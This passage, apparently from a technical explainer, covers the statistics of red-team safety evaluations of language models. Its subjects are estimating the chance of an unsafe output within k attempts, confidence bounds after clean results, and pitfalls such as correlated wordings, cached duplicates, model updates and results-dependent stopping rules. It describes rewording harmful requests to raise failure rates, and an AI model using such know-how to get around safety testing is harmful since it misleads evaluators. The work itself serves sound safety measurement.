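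### From an interval for p to an interval for θ_k

The variance formulas contain p, which the tester doesn't know. Replacing p with c/n gives the *standard error*, an estimate of the estimator's standard deviation. Many evaluators then report the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors as a 95% interval. Milletarì and Kundu point out that this standard error is zero whenever c = 0 or c = n. In the example above, 37% of testers would report a risk of exactly zero with no uncertainty.

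A 95% confidence interval comes from a rule whose intervals contain the true value in at least 95% of repeated tests. The Clopper–Pearson rule, from 1934, gives a better interval and uses the binomial distribution directly. The lower end is the value of p at which c or more unsafe outputs would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the value at which c or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. If c is 0, the lower end is 0, and if c is n, the upper end is 1.

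Since θ_k always rises with p, the tester can pass both ends through the formula:

from 1 − (1 − p_L)^k to 1 − (1 − p_U)^k.

This interval contains θ_k exactly when the original one contains p, so it keeps the same guarantee. With one unsafe output among 100, the interval for p runs from 0.025% to 5.4%. For ten attempts, the interval for θ_k runs from 0.25% to 43%, and the estimate is 10%.

For k = 100, the same data give an estimate of 100% and an interval from 2.5% to 99.6%. The estimate falls outside its own interval because the subset estimate can only be 0 or 1 when k = n, while the interval's endpoints can lie between those values. When k is close to n, the interval is more sensible to report than the estimate.

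Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated evaluations whose true success rates they knew. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval based on the normal distribution contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. They recommend the Wilson interval, another approximation, or a Bayesian interval, and consider Clopper–Pearson too wide.

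But their simulations drew the true rate evenly from 0 to 1, while safety testers mostly deal with rates near 0. With p = 0.01 and n = 100, the normal interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time, the Wilson interval 92% and Clopper–Pearson 98%. A wider interval seems worth accepting here, since one that is too narrow can make a model look safer than it is.

To compute a Bayesian interval, testers start with a prior, a distribution of beliefs about p before the test, and update it with the data. *Don't Pass@k*, by Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, proposes replacing pass@k with Bayesian estimates because its rankings of models are often unstable when there are few samples. With a prior that treats every p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 100 safe outputs give an expected θ_10 of 9.0%, while the subset estimator gives 0. The 9.0% depends heavily on the prior, under which p is as likely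 to be above 0.5 as below it. Testers can estimate a more realistic prior by fitting a beta-binomial model to results from other prompts.

All of these intervals assume a fixed budget. A tester who may stop early because of the results so far needs a confidence sequence instead.

### What no failures can rule out

If all n outputs are safe, only the upper end of the interval is of interest, and a one-sided bound can put the whole allowance for error there. Write 1 − δ for the confidence level. The chance of n safe outputs is (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. The bound is the p at which this chance is δ:

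(1 − p_U)^n = δ, so p_U = 1 − δ^(1/n).

Substituting p_U into the formula for k attempts gives

θ_k ≤ 1 − (1 − p_U)^k = 1 − δ^(k/n).

Only the ratio of n to k matters. With δ = 0.05:

| Outputs sampled, all safe | 95% upper bound on θ_k |
|---|---|
| n = k | 95% |
| n = 2k | 78% |
| n = 10k | 26% |
| n = 30k | 9.5% |
| n = 100k | 3.0% |
| n = 300k | 1.0% |

If all n sampled outputs are safe, the 95% upper bound on p, the chance that a single output is unsafe, is about 3/n. This shortcut from medical statistics is called the "rule of three". After a hundred safe outputs, the chance of at least one unsafe output could still be as high as 26% in ten attempts and 95% in a hundred. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 safe outputs per attempt, or 3,000 for ten attempts.

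*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the bound to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If one attempt at each request produced no failures, the bound on the failure rate would be 0.57%, and the bound on the chance of at least one failure in ten attempts would be 5.6%. These bounds apply to the average over the 520 requests even if their p_i differ, because for a given average, differences between requests only make a result with no failures less likely. They do not apply to any individual request, because the tester tried each one only once, and a single safe output rules out only values of p above 95%.

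### How far a clean result should shift belief

An upper bound doesn't say how much more confident in a model someone should be after a clean test. Kaur compares two hypotheses, one in which the failure rate is p_u and one in which it is some fraction r of that. The *odds* of the riskier hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of the safer one. By Bayes' rule, a clean result in n independent trials multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio

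Λ_0 = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − r p_u)]^n.

A result multiplies the odds by some factor, and the closer that factor is to 1, the weaker the evidence. Kaur defines an evaluation's *evidential ceiling* as the largest factor by which one result can move the odds within a given testing budget. A clean result moves the odds toward safety by this maximum factor.

Suppose a model fails either 0.1% or 0.05% of the time. If it has no failures on 520 prompts, the likelihood ratio Λ_0 is 0.77, so someone who gave the higher rate a 50% probability should lower that to 44%. A single failure among the 520 would instead multiply the odds by 1.54, raising the probability from 50% to 61%. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one unsafe output is 63% at the higher rate and 39% at the lower rate, and a test with no failures barely helps to choose between them.

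At higher rates a clean result is worth more. If p_u is 1%, the same 520 clean prompts lower the probability of the riskier hypothesis from 50% to about 7%. Kaur calculates the *crossing rate*, at which a clean result and a single failure shift the odds by equal factors:

p ≈ ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)).

For n = 520 and r = 0.5, this threshold is 0.13%. The clean result is stronger evidence than the single failure above the threshold and weaker evidence below it. Kaur presents this as an argument for benchmarks, since a clean result can outweigh an observed failure.

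That reading needs care, because a single failure also favours the safer hypothesis when p_u is more than twice the crossing rate. At p_u = 1%, the riskier model should fail about five times in 520 and the safer one about two or three times. One failure is fewer than expected under either hypothesis, and it lowers the probability of the riskier one from 50% to 13%. Kaur notes this reversal. A clean result and a single failure favour different hypotheses, with the clean result being the stronger evidence, only when p_u is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

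The number of clean prompts needed to halve the odds is inversely proportional to the failure rate. It takes 138 at a rate of 1%, 1,386 at 0.1% and about 139,000 at 0.001%. Kaur assumes that a tester could run at most 100,000 prompts and concludes that, for the rarest harms, clean benchmark results cannot provide enough evidence to halve the odds.

These figures depend on comparing a model with one that is half as risky. Comparing it with a model that never fails would give a more favourable figure, Λ_0 = (1 − p_u)^n. With p_u = 0.1% and n = 520 prompts, Λ_0 is 0.59, which is still a modest shift.

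The strength of the evidence also depends on the test, since a clean result means little if unsafe models usually pass or safe models usually fail. In Kaur's illustration, each trial is a whole campaign in which a tester adapts to earlier results. If campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If they succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five failed campaigns in a row cut those odds by a factor of less than eight. An attack success rate measured only on unsafe models would be 90% in both cases.

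### Averages over many prompts

For a benchmark of m prompts, the tester computes the subset estimate for each prompt and averages the results. This average is an unbiased estimate of the mean of the prompts' θ_k values. Its uncertainty depends on whether the tester wants to estimate the mean for these particular prompts or for a larger population they came from.

If the prompts are fixed, the only noise comes from sampling outputs. The variance of the average is the sum of the per-prompt variances divided by m². With n of at least 2k, the tester can estimate each of those without bias as

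[C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]² − C(n − c, 2k) / C(n, 2k).

The first term has expectation Var(θ̂_k) + (1 − p)^(2k) and the second has expectation (1 − p)^(2k), so their difference has expectation Var(θ̂_k). The difference is still 0 for a prompt with no failures, but the errors tend to cancel over many prompts.

If the prompts are a random draw from a population, a second draw would contain easier or harder ones, and this adds to the variance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the split for average scores, and it carries over to θ_k:

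Var(average) = (variance of θ_k across prompts + mean sampling variance) / m.

The tester can estimate the two parts together by dividing the sample standard deviation of the m per-prompt estimates by √m. This works because those estimates differ partly through real differences between prompts and partly through sampling noise. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) calculates its error bars for pass@k this way.

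The two standard errors can be very different. In the earlier benchmark, half the prompts have p = 0 and half have p = 0.2. With m = 100 and k = 10, the averaged value is 44.6%.

| Outputs per prompt | Standard error, fixed prompts | Standard error, randomly drawn prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 points | 5.0 points |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 0.4 points | 4.5 points |

Sampling more outputs per prompt soon makes the fixed-prompt error negligible but hardly changes the larger error, which also accounts for the choice of prompts. Wang (2025) argues in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that the fixed-prompt error is rarely the right one, since most evaluators want to measure more than performance on one list of questions. In safety work, it is appropriate when a developer wants to confirm that a list of known attacks no longer works. The larger error applies to claims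 about harmful requests in general, but it assumes that the prompts represent such requests, and more sampling cannot correct a biased choice of prompts.

A common mistake is to treat all m × n outputs as independent evidence about the population. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, drawing each task's success rate uniformly between 0 and 1. Accounting for which attempts shared a task gave a standard error of 0.073, while treating the 400 attempts as separate tasks gave 0.025.

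Prompts may come in families, such as rewordings of one request, and prompts in the same family tend to fail together. For families of b prompts whose results have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is multiplied by about 1 + (b − 1)ρ, which is called the *design effect*. With b = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so Kaur calculates that a benchmark of 520 such prompts gives about the same precision as 150 independent ones. Miller found that allowing for families roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) therefore recommends planning the number of independent sources as well as the number of problems.

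When n equals k, each prompt gives a single yes or no. If the prompts are independent draws, the number with a failure is binomial, and the Clopper–Pearson interval applies to the averaged value. Kaur discusses a case from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged worse than a standard refusal. The Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.33% to 3.09%. The testers sampled five responses per prompt. If they counted a prompt whenever any of its five responses was bad, the result estimates θ_5. The rate per response, which the card does not report, could be up to five times lower.

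### More prompts or more samples per prompt?

If the total number of outputs is fixed, sampling more outputs per prompt means using fewer prompts. Miller considers the case k = 1 with difficulty spread evenly from 0 to 1. Sampling each question twice instead of once reduces the variance by a third, and sampling it four times reduces it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Doubling the number of questions uses as many outputs as sampling each one twice, but halves the variance. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reached a similar conclusion on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, so its method used new questions first and rewordings only after the new questions ran out.

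For larger k, the answer depends more on how much the prompts differ. Suppose the budget is 10,000 outputs and k = 10. The subset estimator then needs at least ten outputs per prompt.

| Design | Standard error, half p = 0 and half p = 0.2 | Standard error, every p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, 10 outputs each | 1.6 points | 1.0 point |
| 500 prompts, 20 outputs each | 2.1 points | 0.7 points |
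| 100 prompts, 100 outputs each | 4.5 points | 0.6 points |

When prompts differ greatly, it is best to use as many prompts as possible with few outputs each, but if the prompts are identical, more outputs per prompt are better because a larger sample contains many more groups of ten. Real benchmarks look more like the first case, so a tester who wants a population average should usually take many prompts and keep n not far above the largest k of interest.

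Following that advice gives imprecise estimates for individual prompts. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, used about 225 prompts and drew 100 outputs for each at temperature 0, 50 at temperature 0.5 and 20 at temperature 0.8. Even with 20 outputs per prompt, the sampling error in the average θ_10 would be at most about 2 points, but for a single prompt, 20 safe outputs leave the upper bound on θ_10 at 78%. Broadwater justifies the smaller samples by saying that failures are more likely to appear at higher temperatures. But in the paper's calibration run, failures rose only modestly with temperature, which would not make up for a fivefold cut in samples.

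If the list of prompts is fixed, the tester can instead vary the number of outputs per prompt. Kazdan and colleagues show that, for large samples, the variance of the average is lowest when each prompt's share is proportional to

√(p_i (1 − p_i)^(2k − 1)).

A prompt should get the most outputs when p_i = 1/(2k). A prompt needs few outputs if it often fails, because its θ_k is already close to 1, or if it almost never fails, because its θ_k is close to 0. With k = 100, a prompt with p_i = 0.005 should get about 30 times as many outputs as one with p_i = 0.05. The tester doesn't know the p_i beforehand and has to learn them from earlier results, which adds complications.

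### One count behind the whole curve

Testers often plot the estimate for every k from 1 to n. The curve is smooth and always rises or stays level, which can look like strong confirmation from many measurements. For a single prompt, it comes from one number, c. Kazdan and colleagues prove this by showing how each estimate follows from the one before:

θ̂_(k+1) = θ̂_k + (1 − θ̂_k) × c/(n − k).

With one unsafe output among 100, for example, the estimates rise in a straight line, from 1% to 2% to 3% and so on up to 100%. The line would be the same whether p was 0.001 or 0.03.

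According to their lemma, one can also work out c from the estimate at any k, as long as c is neither 0 nor n. But this also requires at least k of the outputs to be safe. Otherwise the estimate is 1, and several values of c fit it equally well.

The errors at different k are therefore correlated. For p = 0.01 and n = 100, the estimates of θ_1 and θ_10 have a correlation above 0.99. If c happens to be too high, the whole curve is too high but still smooth, so its shape doesn't reveal the error. Averaging over m prompts bases the curve on m counts instead of one, but its points still share the same data. For this reason, Kazdan and colleagues object to fitting a straight line through such points by ordinary regression, which assumes independent errors of equal size.

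The dependence helps with intervals because the converted Clopper–Pearson intervals for one prompt all come from the same interval for p. If that interval contains the true p, each converted interval contains its θ_k. A tester can therefore draw a 95% band around the whole curve without widening it to allow for the number of points.

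## What does exchangeability require, and which tests break it?

The variances and intervals in the previous section assume independent attempts with the same p. The subset estimator is unbiased under a weaker assumption, that the attempts are *exchangeable*. This means that shuffling their order does not change their joint probabilities. For example, if exactly one of three attempts is unsafe, it must be equally likely to be the first, second or third.

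Independent attempts with the same p are always exchangeable, but exchangeable attempts may depend on one another. Suppose two of ten recorded outputs are unsafe, and someone draws two of the ten at random without replacement. The chance of drawing unsafe then safe is 2/10 × 8/9, or 0.178, and the chance of safe then unsafe is 8/10 × 2/9, which is the same. The draws are therefore exchangeable, but they are dependent, because the second output is unsafe with probability 1/9 if the first one was and 2/9 if it wasn't.

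Independence alone does not make results exchangeable. If a tester makes one attempt at a setting where the chance of an unsafe output is 0.01, then another where it is 0.2, the results may be independent, but "safe, then unsafe" is much more likely than "unsafe, then safe".

### Why exchangeability is enough

For any group S of k attempts, the expectation of the all-or-nothing rule is

1 − Pr(every attempt in S is safe).

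Shuffle the attempts so that those in S come first. Exchangeability means that the probabilities do not change, so

Pr(every attempt in S is safe) = Pr(the first k attempts are all safe) = 1 − θ_k.

Every group therefore has expectation θ_k, and so does the average over all C(n, k) groups. *Leak@k* (2025), a paper on whether models still reveal information that developers have trained them to forget, proves the estimator unbiased this way. Its proof uses independence only in the last step, to write the chance of k safe outputs as (1 − p)^k. Without that step, the proof also holds for dependent attempts.

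The quantity being estimated is then θ_k for attempts made under the same arrangements as the test. It may not equal 1 − (1 − p̄)^k, where p̄ is now the average chance that a single attempt is unsafe.

### Conditions that attempts share

De Finetti's theorem, from the 1930s, describes what exchangeable attempts look like. If a sequence of 0-or-1 results could go on forever and is exchangeable, it behaves as if chance first picked a failure probability P and every attempt then failed independently with that probability. Averaging over the possible values of P gives

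θ_k = 1 − E[(1 − P)^k].

In a test of a language model, P can stand for anything that all the attempts share but the tester doesn't see. The provider may be running one of two versions of the model, or the developer may have changed the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message). A fault may affect only some servers.

Suppose P is 0 or 0.2 with equal chance. Any one attempt then fails with probability 0.1, whether the attempts share one value of P or each draw their own. If all five share one value, half the time P is 0 and they are all safe. The other half, at least one is unsafe with probability 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.672, so θ_5 is 0.336. If each attempt independently draws its own value, the failures are independent and θ_5 is 1 − 0.9^5 = 0.410.

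Milletarì and Kundu derive the covariance that a shared probability P creates between two attempts. For 0-or-1 results, it equals the variance of P, even though the attempts are independent once P is known. Here that variance is 0.01 and each result has a variance of 0.09, so the correlation is 0.11. Shared conditions make failures cluster, and by Jensen's inequality this can only lower θ_k for a given average failure rate.

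Dependence can also raise θ_k when the sequence is finite. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, discuss an example by the statistician Persi Diaconis in which exactly one of two results is 1, with either order equally likely. If the results are attempts and 1 means unsafe, each attempt is unsafe half the time and θ_2 is 1, while the formula for independent attempts gives 0.75. No distribution of P can produce this pair, because P would always have to be 0 to rule out two unsafe outputs and always have to be 1 to rule out two safe ones.

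Such cases matter less in long sequences. Given the count c, every arrangement of the results is equally likely, so the first k of n attempts behave like k slips drawn from the bag without replacement. Drawing with replacement would make them an exact de Finetti mixture. When results are 0 or 1, a bound by Diaconis and Freedman, which Gavalakis and colleagues review, implies that the probability of any event differs by at most 2k/n between the two kinds of drawing. For the first ten of 10,000 exchangeable attempts, the bound is 0.2 percentage points.

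### One run shows one set of conditions

A tester who samples 1,000 outputs in one session observes a single value of P, so in the example the estimate of θ_5 will settle near 0 or near 0.672. The estimate is unbiased because it averages 0.336 over many sessions, but no single long session will give a value close to 0.336.

The tester couldn't detect this from the data, because results within a session are exactly those of independent attempts with a fixed p and would pass any test for independence. The Clopper–Pearson interval also narrows around θ_5 under that session's conditions instead of the average over conditions. To learn about variation between sessions, the tester has to run several, compute the subset estimate in each, and average the results. The table shows the effect of dividing 1,000 outputs in different ways.

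| Design | Standard deviation of the estimate of θ_5 |
|---|---|
| 1 session of 1,000 outputs | 0.34 |
| 10 sessions of 100 outputs | 0.11 |
| 100 sessions of 10 outputs | 0.04 |

The sessions must differ in the condition that matters. A hundred sessions on the same afternoon, for example, could all use the same version of the model. The tester can estimate the standard error from the scatter of the session estimates, as with randomly drawn prompts, but only if conditions are independent across sessions.

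Whether to average over conditions depends on the question. Someone who retries a request five times in a minute probably faces the same conditions each time, so 0.336 better describes their chance of getting at least one unsafe output before the conditions are known. For five people who try on different days, the chance is closer to 0.410.

### Ten wordings with ten samples each

Attempts also may or may not use the same wording for a request, and wording can have a very large effect on the probability of a harmful output. Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 rewrite each of 309 harmful queries in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model under test. The rewrites generally kept the meaning, but some changed the estimated probability of a harmful output by several orders of magnitude. For one query about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in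 a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful rewrite. The 19% is the highest of 25 estimates, so it doesn't show the effect of a typical rewrite.

Suppose a tester writes ten wordings of one request and samples ten outputs for each. Two wordings produce five unsafe outputs each, and the other eight produce none. The tester can now ask two different questions about five attempts.

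The first is the chance of at least one unsafe output when someone picks a wording at random and *retries it* five times. The tester computes the subset estimate for each wording and averages them. For each of the two wordings with five unsafe outputs out of ten, the subset estimate for five attempts is 1 − 1/252, or 0.996. The estimate is 0 for the other eight wordings, so the average over all ten is 0.199.

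The second is how likely a failure is when someone uses a *fresh wording* each time. Here a group should contain one output from each of k different wordings. If c_w is the number of unsafe outputs for wording w, the estimator is

The estimated chance that at least one output is unsafe is 1 − the average of ∏ (1 − c_w/10), where the product is over the wordings in a group and the average is over all groups of k wordings.

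Each factor is the observed share of safe outputs for one wording. If the wordings are independent draws from a larger population, the expected product of k factors is (1 − p̄)^k, where p̄ is the average failure probability over that population. Ten wordings form 252 groups of five. Of these, 56 contain neither of the two risky wordings, 140 contain one and 56 contain both, so the average product is (56 × 1 + 140 × 0.5 + 56 × 0.25)/252 = 0.556. The estimated chance of at least one unsafe output is therefore 1 − 0.556 = 0.444.

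| Calculation | What the five attempts are | Estimate of θ_5 |
|---|---|---|
| Subset estimate per wording, then averaged | One wording, retried | 0.199 |
| One output from each of five wordings | A fresh wording each time | 0.444 |
| Subset estimate from all 100 outputs pooled | A mixture | 0.416 |

Pooling ignores which output came from which wording. Only a third of the possible groups of five outputs come from five different wordings, and almost none come from just one. The pooled estimate therefore tends to be too high for someone who retries the same wording and too low for someone who changes the wording each time. Sampling more outputs per wording does not help, because groups would still contain repeated wordings. Only adding wordings makes the repeats rarer.

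The 100 outputs are not exchangeable, because two outputs from the same wording are more likely to fail together than two from different wordings. Shuffling the records would make them formally exchangeable, since their order would be random. But the subset estimator would still give the chance of at least one unsafe output among five picked at random from this collection, and nobody uses the model that way.

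The number of wordings also limits what the test can show. If the ten wordings are a random sample, the standard error is about 0.13 for the retry estimate and about 0.25 for the fresh-wording estimate. The tester can find the second figure with the jackknife, which means leaving out one wording at a time and seeing how much the estimate moves. The retry estimate requires at least k samples per wording, while the fresh-wording estimate requires at least k wordings, though one sample of each is enough.

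In a benchmark with many requests, the tester computes an estimate for each request from that request's own wordings, then averages the estimates. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* does this with variants of each task, made by adding typos or by splitting the same text into tokens differently.

### Copies that look like attempts

Some records in a test may be copies of earlier attempts. A cache may return a stored output when a prompt is repeated, or a program that retries after a network error may log one output twice. Suppose a tester generates ten outputs, one of them unsafe, and each appears twice in the log. The correct subset estimate for five attempts is 0.5, but using the log's 20 records, two of them unsafe, gives 0.447.

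The estimate falls because a group of five can now contain both an output and its copy. With more copies of each output, it would approach the plug-in estimate of 0.410, which also allows repeated outputs in a group. The copies also make intervals too narrow, because they double the apparent sample size without adding evidence.

Reusing a random number seed also produces copies. A seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, and the same seed produces the same sequence of "random" choices. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a feature in SGLang, a program for running language models, that lets users set a seed for each request and get repeatable outputs even above temperature 0. This is useful for checking results, but each attempt in a test needs its own seed, because a tester who used the same seed 100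 times would get one output and 99 copies.

Deleting outputs with identical text is an unreliable way to remove copies, because real attempts can produce the same text. For example, a model may give the same short refusal in 90 of 100 real attempts and a different unsafe text in each of the other ten. Deleting the repeated refusals would leave one refusal and ten unsafe outputs, raising the observed failure rate from 10% to 91%. It is safer to turn off caching, give each request its own identifier, and remove only records that share an identifier.

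Broadwater's April 2026 study of repeated sampling included a check of this kind, which counted the unique samples for every combination of model, prompt and temperature in its calibration run. Every combination had exactly 100, and Broadwater found no sign of collapsed, duplicated or batched outputs. "Unique" more likely means separate records than different texts, because the run included temperature 0, where many identical texts would be expected. If so, the check rules out missing and double-logged samples but would not detect a cache that returned an old text under a new record number.

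Another mistake is to count parts of one attempt as separate attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on code written by AI agents, objects to setting the formula's n to the number of test cases run on a single program. Passing nine of ten tests is not the same as writing nine correct programs out of ten. The equivalent in safety testing would be to have a judge score the same output ten times and enter n = 10.

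### Repeats at temperature 0

If decoding is fully deterministic, a prompt fails either every time or never, so one output per prompt is enough and θ_k is the same for every k. If 5% of prompts fail, a person who tries one prompt ten times has a 5% chance of seeing a failure, but the pooled formula gives about 40%.

In practice, outputs often still vary at temperature 0. In an experiment described in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers requested 1,000 answers to one question from a large Qwen model at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with one token and eight with another. The answers differed because the number of requests the server handled together varied. This can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because of rounding, a different order can give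 a slightly different result, which can be enough to change the most likely token. After the researchers rewrote the calculations to avoid this, all 1,000 answers were identical.

This variation depends on server load, so attempts sent at the same moment may be affected in the same way. Spreading attempts over different times shows the variation better than sending them all in one batch.

Broadwater's results suggest how close real tests can come to the deterministic case. With three samples per prompt at temperature 0, about 14.4% of outputs from four models failed, and 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures. That share would have been 63% if every pair had the same p, and 85.6% if each pair either always or never failed. The observed share is much closer to the deterministic figure, although large differences in p between prompts could also produce it.

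### Mixed settings, updates and memory

Outputs sampled at different temperatures come from different distributions, so a tester should estimate θ_k separately for each temperature, as Broadwater does for the failure rate. Pooling that study's 100, 50 and 20 outputs per prompt would give temperature 0 a weight of 59% only because it was sampled most. The direction of the resulting error is hard to guess. In Broadwater's companion paper, the failure rate of GPT-OSS-20B fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at temperature 0.8. If users work at a mixture of temperatures, the tester can pick a temperature at random for each attempt, in the proportions users choose. This makes the attempts exchangeable again, but the estimate then applies to a person whose temperature changes from one attempt to the next.

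Changes to the model or its servers during a test cause a similar problem. Suppose a provider updates a model halfway through 100 attempts, raising p from 0 to 0.2. The subset estimate for five attempts will average about 0.41, but the true value is 0 before the update and 0.672 after it.

Outsiders may have no way to see such changes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that lowered the quality of Claude's responses in August and early September 2025. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how the company spread traffic. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so one tester's attempts could all have been affected while another's on the same day were not. Anthropic reports effects on quality, not safety, so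 the faults may not have changed how often Claude gave unsafe answers.

Testers can limit the effect of model changes during testing by using a fixed version where one is available and recording the time of each attempt. They can also collect one output for every prompt before collecting a second for any of them, so that a change affects all prompts alike instead of only the last ones.

If the attempts are exchangeable, the unsafe outputs are equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence, so the order of the results can be used as a check. Suppose ten of 100 outputs are unsafe, with two in the first half and eight in the second. A split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time by chance, so even this fourfold difference is only weak evidence that the rate of unsafe outputs changed. The check has little power when failures are rare, and it cannot detect a condition that stays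 the same throughout the test.

Memory breaks exchangeability more directly. If a tester keeps asking in one conversation, the model's context includes its earlier answers, and a first refusal may make later ones more likely. Suppose the first attempt fails with probability 10% and every later one with probability 2%. The chance of at least one failure is 17% in the first five attempts but just under 10% in any later five. For five attempts, the subset estimator applied to 100 attempts from that conversation would give about 10% on average, far below the 17% chance for someone starting a new conversation.

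Testers can keep attempts exchangeable by opening a new conversation for each one, with any memory feature turned off. If an AI agent can change files or accounts, the tester also has to restore the starting state before each attempt. To test persistence within one conversation, the tester treats the whole conversation of k attempts as the unit, runs many such conversations, and records whether each contains an unsafe output. Attackers who learn from earlier attempts also need to be tested as whole sequences of attempts. Letting early results decide how many samples to take breaks the estimator's guarantee even when the attempts are exchangeable.

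### Tested attempts and real ones

A test can meet all these conditions and still fail to predict what users will see. For that, the users' attempts must also be exchangeable with the tested ones, meaning that the two sets differ only by chance. They may not be exchangeable if users word requests differently or reach the model through a product with its own system prompt and tools.

The estimate can also be wrong if testers and users send different mixes of requests. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, restated here for failures, one request fails 20% of the time and another 80%. If testers pick the first three times as often as the second, the average failure rate is 35%. If users do the opposite, it is 65%. A tester who knows the users' mix can correct for this by computing θ_k for each request and weighting the results by how often users send it, but weighting can't correct for requests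 that the test left out.

Angell and colleagues show that prediction can work well when the two sets match. They split their 7,725 rewritten queries at random, used 30% for estimation, and predicted how likely the worst query in an unseen set was to exceed various levels of risk. The predictions were close to what they found in the other 70%. The random split made the two sets exchangeable by design, and it could put different rewrites of the same query in both. Real users' queries, however, don't come from the same pool as the test's, and the researchers call estimation on realistic user queries a valuable next step.

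## Why must the number of samples be fixed in advance?

The subset estimator works because an unsafe output is equally likely to appear at any position in the sequence. A tester who uses the results to decide when to stop can break this property, even if the attempts are independent and share the same p. For example, if sampling ends at the first unsafe output, the unsafe output is always last.

A *stopping rule* determines when sampling ends. The simplest is a fixed number of samples, which causes no bias. A cut-off unrelated to the results, such as a session that closes at six o'clock, also causes no bias as long as it leaves at least k outputs. The bias comes from rules that depend on the results. Some are deliberate, such as stopping to save money once an attack works. Others are harder to recognize as rules, as when a tester doubts a clean result and runs a few more samples.

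### Stopping at the first failure

Suppose a tester samples until the first unsafe output, which takes N attempts. The count c is then always 1, so the subset formula gives k/N when N is at least k. When N is less than k, the run contains no group of k outputs, and the usual code returns 1. The true θ_k is the chance that N is at most k.

N equals j with probability p(1 − p)^(j − 1), so the expected estimate is

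θ_k + Σ (k/j) p (1 − p)^(j − 1), summed over every j above k.

The runs with N ≤ k contribute exactly θ_k to the expected estimate, so the sum is the bias. With p = 0.01 and k = 10, the true value is 0.096 and the sum is 0.179, so the expected estimate is 0.275.

| k (p = 0.01) | True θ_k | Expected subset estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.275 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.852 |

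Short runs cause most of the overestimation. A run that happens to end at the 20th attempt gives an estimate of 0.5 for k = 10, and no long run can offset that because no estimate can fall below 0.

Stopping at the first failure does not distort the totals. When p = 0.01, a first-failure run has one unsafe output and lasts 100 attempts on average, and 1/100 is the correct rate. By Wald's identity, the expected number of unsafe outputs, c, equals p times the expected number of attempts, N, for any stopping rule with a finite expected length. But the average of c/N is a different quantity from the average of c divided by the average of N. *Win Rates at First-Passage Times* (2025) explains, for random walks, that the classical theorems on stopping deal with sums and do not directly cover a ratio whose denominator depends on the path. A tester who repeats first-failure runs on one prompt should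 therefore divide the total failures by the total attempts.

### Sampling more after a clean start

Milder rules also cause bias. Suppose a tester draws ten outputs, stops if any is unsafe, and draws ten more if all are safe. With p = 0.05, the first batch is clean 60% of the time. The observed failure rate then has expectation

0.05 + 0.599 × (0.5/20) = 0.065.

The first term comes from runs that stop after ten outputs. The second comes from runs whose first ten outputs were all safe. These would have counted as 0 if sampling had stopped there, but they continue and may produce a failure. As a result, the estimate of p is 30% too high on average. For k = 10, the true chance of at least one unsafe output is 0.401, but the subset estimator averages 0.536.

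The reverse rule makes a model look safer than it is. Suppose the tester accepts a clean batch but draws ten more outputs after a failure, to check whether it was a fluke. If the true rate is p = 0.05, the expected estimate is then only 0.035. Each extra sample is sound evidence, but the tester collects it only when the first batch contains a failure. Similarly, a developer who reruns only the prompts that produced alarming outputs will, on average, underestimate the risk.

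### Counting the orders a rule allows

There is a general way to remove the bias. Suppose a test ends after n attempts with c unsafe outputs. Each particular order of the results has probability p^c (1 − p)^(n − c), but the stopping rule makes some orders impossible. If K orders remain possible, the probability of ending at this point is

K × p^c (1 − p)^(n − c).

Given the end point, the K orders are equally likely, whatever p is. The first attempt's score is an unbiased estimate of p, and averaging it over those K orders gives the share that begin with an unsafe output, so that share is also unbiased. Bibbona and Rubba (2011), in *Boundary crossing Random Walks, clinical trials and multinomial sequential estimation*, state this result for any number of possible outcomes and credit the two-outcome case to Girshick, Mosteller and Savage (1946). The result requires the plan to be *closed*,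 which means that sampling is certain to end.

The same argument works for θ_k, starting from the all-or-nothing rule for the first k attempts:

θ̂_k = 1 − K_k/K,

where K_k is the number of possible orders that begin with k safe outputs. The one extra condition is that the tester never abandons a clean run before k attempts. With a fixed budget, K is C(n, c) and K_k is C(n − k, c), which gives the subset estimator again.

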